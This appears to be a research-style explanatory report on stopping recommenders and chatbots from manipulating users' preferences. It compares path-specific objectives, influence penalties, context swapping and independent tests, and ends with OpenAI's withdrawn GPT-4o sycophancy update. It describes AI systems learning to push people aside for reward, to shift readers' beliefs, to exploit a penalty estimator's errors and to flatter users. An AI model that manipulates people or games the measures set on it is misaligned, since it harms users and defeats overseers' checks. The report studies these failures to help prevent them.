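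Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too long and earns only 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river, which earns nothing by itself, and then take the short way. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed, training scores the short way as though the person were still there. Pushing the person and taking the short way then earns 0, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

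A penalty of more than 9 points would also prevent the push if the estimator detected it. With a penalty of 11 points, pushing would still score higher on average than the long way if the estimator detected fewer than 82 percent of pushes. The path-specific score doesn't depend on detecting pushes.

The agent can still respond to changes it didn't aim for. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that took a random action 10 percent of the time. It occasionally pushed the person by accident, then took the short route because it was clear. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 points for each push.

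### What training can no longer exploit

Removing the incentive changes the effect of a wrong model in the crime-story example. The recommender's engagement was 6θ − ½θ², where θ is how strongly it promotes crime stories. A penalty based on a wrong model of readers led training to choose θ = 4, which shifted readers' interest by 16. Suppose 4θ of the 6θ comes from readers' increased interest in crime, and the other 2θ from readers who wanted those stories anyway. A path-specific objective counts only the 2θ, so the score becomes 2θ − ½θ². Training then chooses θ = 2, and the true shift is 4.

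The designer's wrong forecast of the shift does not affect this choice. A penalty with the right model did better than the path-specific objective, with a shift of only 1.44, because that objective does not penalize the influence that remains.

The designer needs to know how the 6 points divide. Someone who credited 3 points to existing interest would get θ = 3 and a shift of 9. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't determine this division, except for effects that last a single step. Suppose a story leads someone to subscribe to a crime newsletter. The newsletter brings in clicks directly, by putting links in the reader's inbox, and indirectly, by changing the reader's tastes. Calculating the path-specific score requires click data from readers who receive the newsletter but whose tastes have developed as though they had never subscribed, and no experiment can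 produce such readers.

A simulator can calculate what people would do, and in some cases milder assumptions may at least put limits on the answer. Path-specific objectives therefore still rely on a model of people, and training may find policies whose engagement the model overestimates. But training can't raise the score by finding policies whose influence the model underestimates, because the score contains no estimate of influence, so the system has no measure to evade within the part of the world marked as delicate.

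### A test on the simulated news site

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where selection among recommenders had made readers' interests change more. They marked those interests as delicate. They left loyalty, which determines how often each type of reader visits, unmarked because they saw nothing wrong with earning it through good service. Every ten steps, the simulation compared the recommenders for selection using a score calculated from default interests.

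They tried three defaults: interests fixed at their starting values, interests as they would develop under random recommendations, and a rule that slightly strengthened each type of reader's favorite topic at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before.

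The drift continued because readers in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. A recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive eliminated only the extra drift that selection had rewarded.

### Blind spots in the list

The designers intended the loyalty figures to stay unchanged, but those figures also show what happens to anything left off the list by mistake. A site that marked tastes as delicate but forgot beliefs would still reward its recommender for changing beliefs. Influence can also relocate. In the first two-channel model, removing the reward for changing tastes raises influence on beliefs as much as an unlimited penalty does. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment showed no clear sign of relocation into loyalty, though it tested only one pair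 of channels.

Marking the right thing as off limits may not protect it if something unmarked changes along with it. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players in a way that increases purchases. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword concludes that it is better than a cheaper one, although the two are equally good. The designer marks the player's ranking of the swords as off limits, so training calculates purchases from the original ranking. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, and the calculation still includes that change.

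Suppose the defeats that make players overrate the sword also teach them something else that makes them spend more. Training will keep selecting those opponents, and players will keep overrating the sword. Armstrong and Gorman argue that a system can learn this way to act as though it were manipulating what the designer tried to protect. In reply, one of the researchers who developed the incentive diagrams agreed that a system can still influence something it has no incentive to influence. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the term partly to distinguish deliberate control from side effects.

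The designer could also mark knowledge of the game, and then anything else that turns out to matter. Another comment on the critique notes that each addition makes the system worse at increasing purchases. A designer willing to accept a large enough drop in performance could simply choose opponents at random.

### Moving learners between audiences

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which needs no list and no model of people. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes a bad forecast to ease the next round, the benefit goes to the learner that moves into that copy next. Selection compares the learners with one another, so the one that made the bad forecast falls behind.

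Swapping worked in the two-number problem and in the game that learners play against their past selves. Behavior that traded present reward for future reward fell nearly to the level seen without selection. One exception was a group of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In a larger set of Q-learning runs, 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated without swapping, and none did with it.

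Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. The copies of the recommender start with identical readers, but the readers diverge as recommendations change them, so after a swap each copy has to predict the interests of a different audience. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping slowed learning when they didn't use selection and had no significant effect on the shift in readers when they did. Farquhar and colleagues saw less drift at first because the recommenders learned slowly. Training on varied audiences later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger than without swapping.

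### Influence that nobody rewarded

If a system has no incentive to influence people, its safety depends on how it affects them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if such accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

Adding a third route can make the ice-cream example unstable. Suppose this route earns 2 points and runs so close to the person that the agent will knock them into the river, although it gains nothing by doing so. The path-specific score is higher for this route than for the long way. Adding a penalty to that score would stop the agent from taking the route, even with a weak estimator. Since the route's advantage is 1 point, a penalty of 11 points would work if the estimator detected only about one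 knock in ten. Removing the incentive first therefore makes a weak penalty much more useful.

One example is enough to show that something is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others try to influence them from many directions. But they also note that the content a person finds most interesting might happen to radicalize them. In the experiment on X, seven weeks of an algorithmic feed changed some users' political opinions. This is evidence against stability if the feed's training hadn't rewarded the change, which the experiment didn't establish.

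In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, so they define an incentive for influence more broadly. Under their definition, the incentive exists whenever every optimal policy would make people's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing, even if the difference is a side effect.

### The reluctant poet

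By that definition, judging a system by people's initial or natural preferences can create an incentive for influence, as with the assistant that pushes the would-be poet into a life he will hate. He rates each step of that life at −10, and Carroll and colleagues note that the assistant would act the same however low the rating was. An assistant trained on how satisfied he feels at the time would leave him alone, so here the remedy causes influence that the more usual objective would have avoided.

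The assistant gains from his being a poet, not from the dislike of poetry that follows. If he can become a poet only by becoming more motivated, a designer could prevent this by marking his motivation as delicate. The assistant would then also gain nothing from motivating people who would be grateful for it.

The influence penalty from 2022 has another weakness, even when its weights are so large that only baseline preferences count. It applies those preferences to the items people pick after their preferences have changed. With β at 1, the reader with weights of 0.4 for sensational stories and 0.6 for dry ones picks the dry story 55 percent of the time, for an average value of 0.51. If the recommender changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the reader picks it 69 percent of the time, and the value by the original weights rises to 0.54. Exaggerating an existing taste can therefore still raise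 the measured value. A path-specific objective that marked preferences as delicate would also simulate the picks from default preferences, which would remove this gain.

### Forbidding influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule much stricter than Kanwal and Tran's budget, which permits some change. The system maximizes people's satisfaction as they feel it, but may use only policies under which their preferences develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing.

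The rule protects the would-be poet, but in four of the paper's five examples, the best policy it permits is inaction. In the fifth, a recommender shows ordinary news instead of clickbait, which the paper also counts as inaction. One of the four involves a personal-training assistant whose user, Diana, is lying tired on the couch. A nudge would energize her, and she would then be glad of it, but the assistant can't nudge her because that would change what she wants.

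A looser rule would allow influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about rated the policy at least as highly as inaction. The assistant still couldn't nudge Diana, because her tired self objects. But the rule permits some influence that isn't clearly good. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can convince him that he needs three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Every version of him prefers two units to one, so the rule allows this influence. Yet his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his target.

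## How can one tell reduced influence from hidden influence?

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to penalized and unpenalized systems, then compare how much they change on survey or behavioral measures that played no part in training. If people using the penalized system change less on those measures too, the reduction is probably real. Other tests can show where an estimator has gone wrong. All of these tests become less informative if a company starts training its systems to pass them.

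### Why a test loses value once training responds to it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example about detecting misaligned AI, and the same arithmetic applies to influence. Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce a recommender with little influence, and a test passes 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, the test passes 90 low-influence recommenders and 90 others, so a recommender that passes has a 50 percent chance of being low-influence.

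If the designer adds the test to the training score, and training can easily make a failing recommender pass without reducing its influence, nearly every recommender will pass. The chance that a passing one has little influence then falls back to about 10 percent.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a measure can also improve the system. If training on the test raised the share of low-influence recommenders to 60 percent, the designer would learn nothing from a pass but would still do better than by holding the test back. Holding it back also takes more runs. Only 18 percent of those in the example pass, so the designer would need five or six on average to get a pass. Since the runs probably resemble one another, each failure is also evidence that the training method rarely works.

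A designer who penalizes influence is betting that training on an estimate of influence will reduce the influence itself more than it makes the estimate less accurate. To check, the designer needs other measures of influence that are not used in training.

Those measures can also become less reliable with repeated use. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* likens releasing only updates that pass a user-retention test to training on retention. Likewise, a company that keeps adjusting a recommender until it passes a survey is optimizing for the survey. The company could use one survey for routine decisions and save another for a final check before release.

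### Outcomes outside the training score

One option is to ask people what they think of the content they see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to rate the first ten tweets chosen by the site's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, but that measure did not reveal this dissatisfaction.

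Satisfaction doesn't measure influence. Bob, the man a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, was very satisfied afterward. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the tweets users saw contained less partisan hostility, but mainly because there was less hostility toward the user's own side. A designer would therefore need to measure beliefs and behavior as well as satisfaction.

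Measuring several outcomes can reveal a trade-off that measuring only one would miss. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They compared five alternative rankings with a control group, using 9,386 people in all, and chose ten outcomes in advance. On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, but people's reports of their experiences on the sites worsened by 0.038.

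*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling result from a smaller experiment, in which an extension hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as toxic. Over six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control groups, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so missing posts alone can't explain the result. Loneliness also increased, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter removed some social contact along with the hostility.

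Researchers can measure what people do after talking with a chatbot. In studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could, for instance, sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a cause. In conversations about public policy, telling the chatbot to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8 to 30.3 percent without making it significantly more persuasive. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for dangerous manipulation abilities in its safety framework, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes these studies as a foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

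Measured influence also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In these studies, the control group read cards that favored one side, so the results show how much more or less the chatbot moved people than the cards did. In the health study, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views, though it may still have influenced them. The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States. A penalized chatbot that passes in one setting may therefore fail in another.

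### Which groups to compare

A platform needs at least three randomly assigned groups: one using the penalized system, one using an equally capable system without the penalty, and one receiving random recommendations. In the first two-channel model, the penalty raised influence on beliefs from 3 to 4.5. A survey of only the penalized and random groups would detect the 4.5 but couldn't show whether the penalty had raised or lowered influence, because the 3 comes from the unpenalized group.

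An older recommender can replace the random one if random recommendations would be too unpleasant to use. The comparison then shows only how much influence has changed since the older version. In either case, the platform should count people who leave and include some new users.

People don't always stay in their assigned groups. In the X experiment, about 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, according to Gauthier and colleagues. If the other 15 percent ignored their assignment entirely, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would appear as 0.085, and researchers would need 38 percent more participants to detect it. A platform that controls the feeds itself can mostly avoid this problem.

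The test should also continue after the recommender retrains. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. The platform showed the clips to a randomly chosen group between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent, and total use rose by 2.18 percent during the campaign week. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

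Luo and colleagues attribute this to retraining. The recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and retraining on their responses to the clips led it to show them more. An influence penalty also changes what people see, and therefore the data the recommender is trained on next. If all groups share one model, retraining can then change what the comparison groups see. Training a separate model on each group's data would prevent this, although the smaller groups might get worse recommendations.

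### Refitting the estimator

A designer can also fit a new estimator to data from the penalized system and compare its reading with the original estimator's. In the crime-story example, the original estimator predicted a shift of 4 at the promotion level that training chose, while the true shift was 16. If the designer could measure the shift accurately at that level, a refitted straight line would correctly give 16.

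Refitting can correct errors that came from limited data. When a designer picked the policy with the lowest estimated influence from 1,000, the estimated reduction averaged 4.6, but the real reduction averaged only 2.3. A second estimator with errors independent of the first's would estimate an average reduction of 2.3 for the chosen policies, because its errors played no part in the choice.

But if both estimators assume the wrong choice model or leave out beliefs, their estimates may agree and still be wrong. A large disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. To see how much disagreement to expect by chance, the designer can refit the estimator to several random samples of the same data.

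The new data should include people who received random recommendations. The penalized system's own logs may contain little information about how preferences would develop without the system's influence, so an estimator fitted only to those logs could get the influenced preferences right but the baseline wrong. Training against the new estimator would also start the problem again, so the designer would need fresh data and another refit after each round.

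### Raising optimization strength in steps

A single comparison can't show whether the penalty will still reduce influence under stronger training. A designer can investigate this by training several versions, for example selecting one from 10 candidates, another from 100 and a third from 1,000, and taking an independent measurement of each version's influence.

The gap between the estimate and the independent measure can widen even while the penalty is working. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubled both the gap and the real reduction. With heavy-tailed errors, the real reduction would eventually shrink. The designer should stop increasing optimization once the independent measure stops improving, even if the estimate keeps improving.

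These results apply only to the levels tested. A penalty that works with 1,000 candidates could still fail with a million. Each step also exposes more people to a system that might influence them in unexpected ways, so the designer should start with small groups and check the results before continuing. A simulator not used in training could reveal some failures first, but it might have the same errors as the training simulator.

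### Finding an effect on a few people

Suppose a penalized chatbot shifts the beliefs of 2 percent of its users by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average then moves by only 0.02 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If d is 0.02, the test needs about 39,000 people per group.

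If researchers can identify the vulnerable users beforehand, d is 1 and they need only about 16 per group. Finding those 16 means screening about 800 people, or 1,600 for both groups. Even if only half of the people selected by screening are truly vulnerable, d is 0.5 and 63 people per group are enough.

Researchers who don't know who is vulnerable may test many subgroups. If they test 20 at the 5 percent threshold and there are no real effects, they will get one false alarm on average. Dividing the threshold by 20 would control this, but would nearly double the number of people needed in each subgroup. They also have to test the right characteristics, which may not be obvious, as in the experiment where a chatbot used people's favorite colors to find vulnerable users. To find these characteristics, researchers could first vary details about simulated users and see which ones change the chatbot's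 behavior.

Effects can differ between subgroups even when the average effect is easy to detect. In the toxicity experiment, symptoms rose by 0.21 standard deviations among people who mainly used X but only 0.01 among those who mainly used Reddit.

If a few people change a lot, comparing extremes can work better than comparing averages. Suppose 2 percent of users shift by three standard deviations. Detecting this by comparing averages would take about 4,700 people per group, while comparing the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average would take about 1,750.

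Adjusting for the same people's earlier answers also reduces the sample needed. If their answers before and after the test have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls from 39,000 to about 14,000. Stray and colleagues made this adjustment, which helped them detect an average effect of only 0.027.

### Reading the results together

The table covers cases where the estimator shows less influence for the penalized system than for an equally capable unpenalized one. It lists what other results would suggest and how they could mislead.

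| Other result for the penalized system | Likely meaning | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measures also show less influence | A real reduction | The measures may have the same omissions as the estimator |
| Independent measures show more influence | Relocation | The penalty may have removed something people valued |
| Independent measures show no difference | Training exploited the estimator's errors | The test may have included too few people |
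| The reading rises sharply after refitting | The original estimate was too low | The new estimator may have errors of its own |
| Engagement is unchanged | Unclear, but worth investigating | Better recommendations may have replaced the lost engagement |

The toxicity experiment shows why an increase on an independent measure doesn't prove relocation. People's symptoms worsened, but the extension applied a fixed rule and wasn't searching for another way to affect them. A designer could check for a similar side effect by blocking the items that the penalized recommender avoids in the unpenalized one, without retraining it. If people's beliefs change just as much as they do with the penalized one, the missing items are a more likely explanation than relocation.

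Unchanged engagement is even harder to interpret. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarization overall, yet daily desktop use of X rose by about 0.32 minutes while use of Facebook and Reddit fell. A system can evidently keep people's attention while influencing them less in at least one respect.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

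The update had no influence penalty, but it shows how several tests can miss the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's review had four main parts:

- Automated evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat quality and personality. They generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
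- Experts talked with the model. Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.
- A small group of ordinary users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different people. They seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

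That approval wasn't an independent check, because the update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test also tracked how people used the model, but people can use a chatbot regularly because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version brought users back more often.

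OpenAI's accounts describe the model's replies but don't measure how much those replies changed people. A better test would have been to follow randomly assigned users for several weeks and ask about their beliefs, their decisions and how much they relied on the chatbot.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction may be a better training signal than immediate approval, but once a model trains on it, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the model is good for its users.
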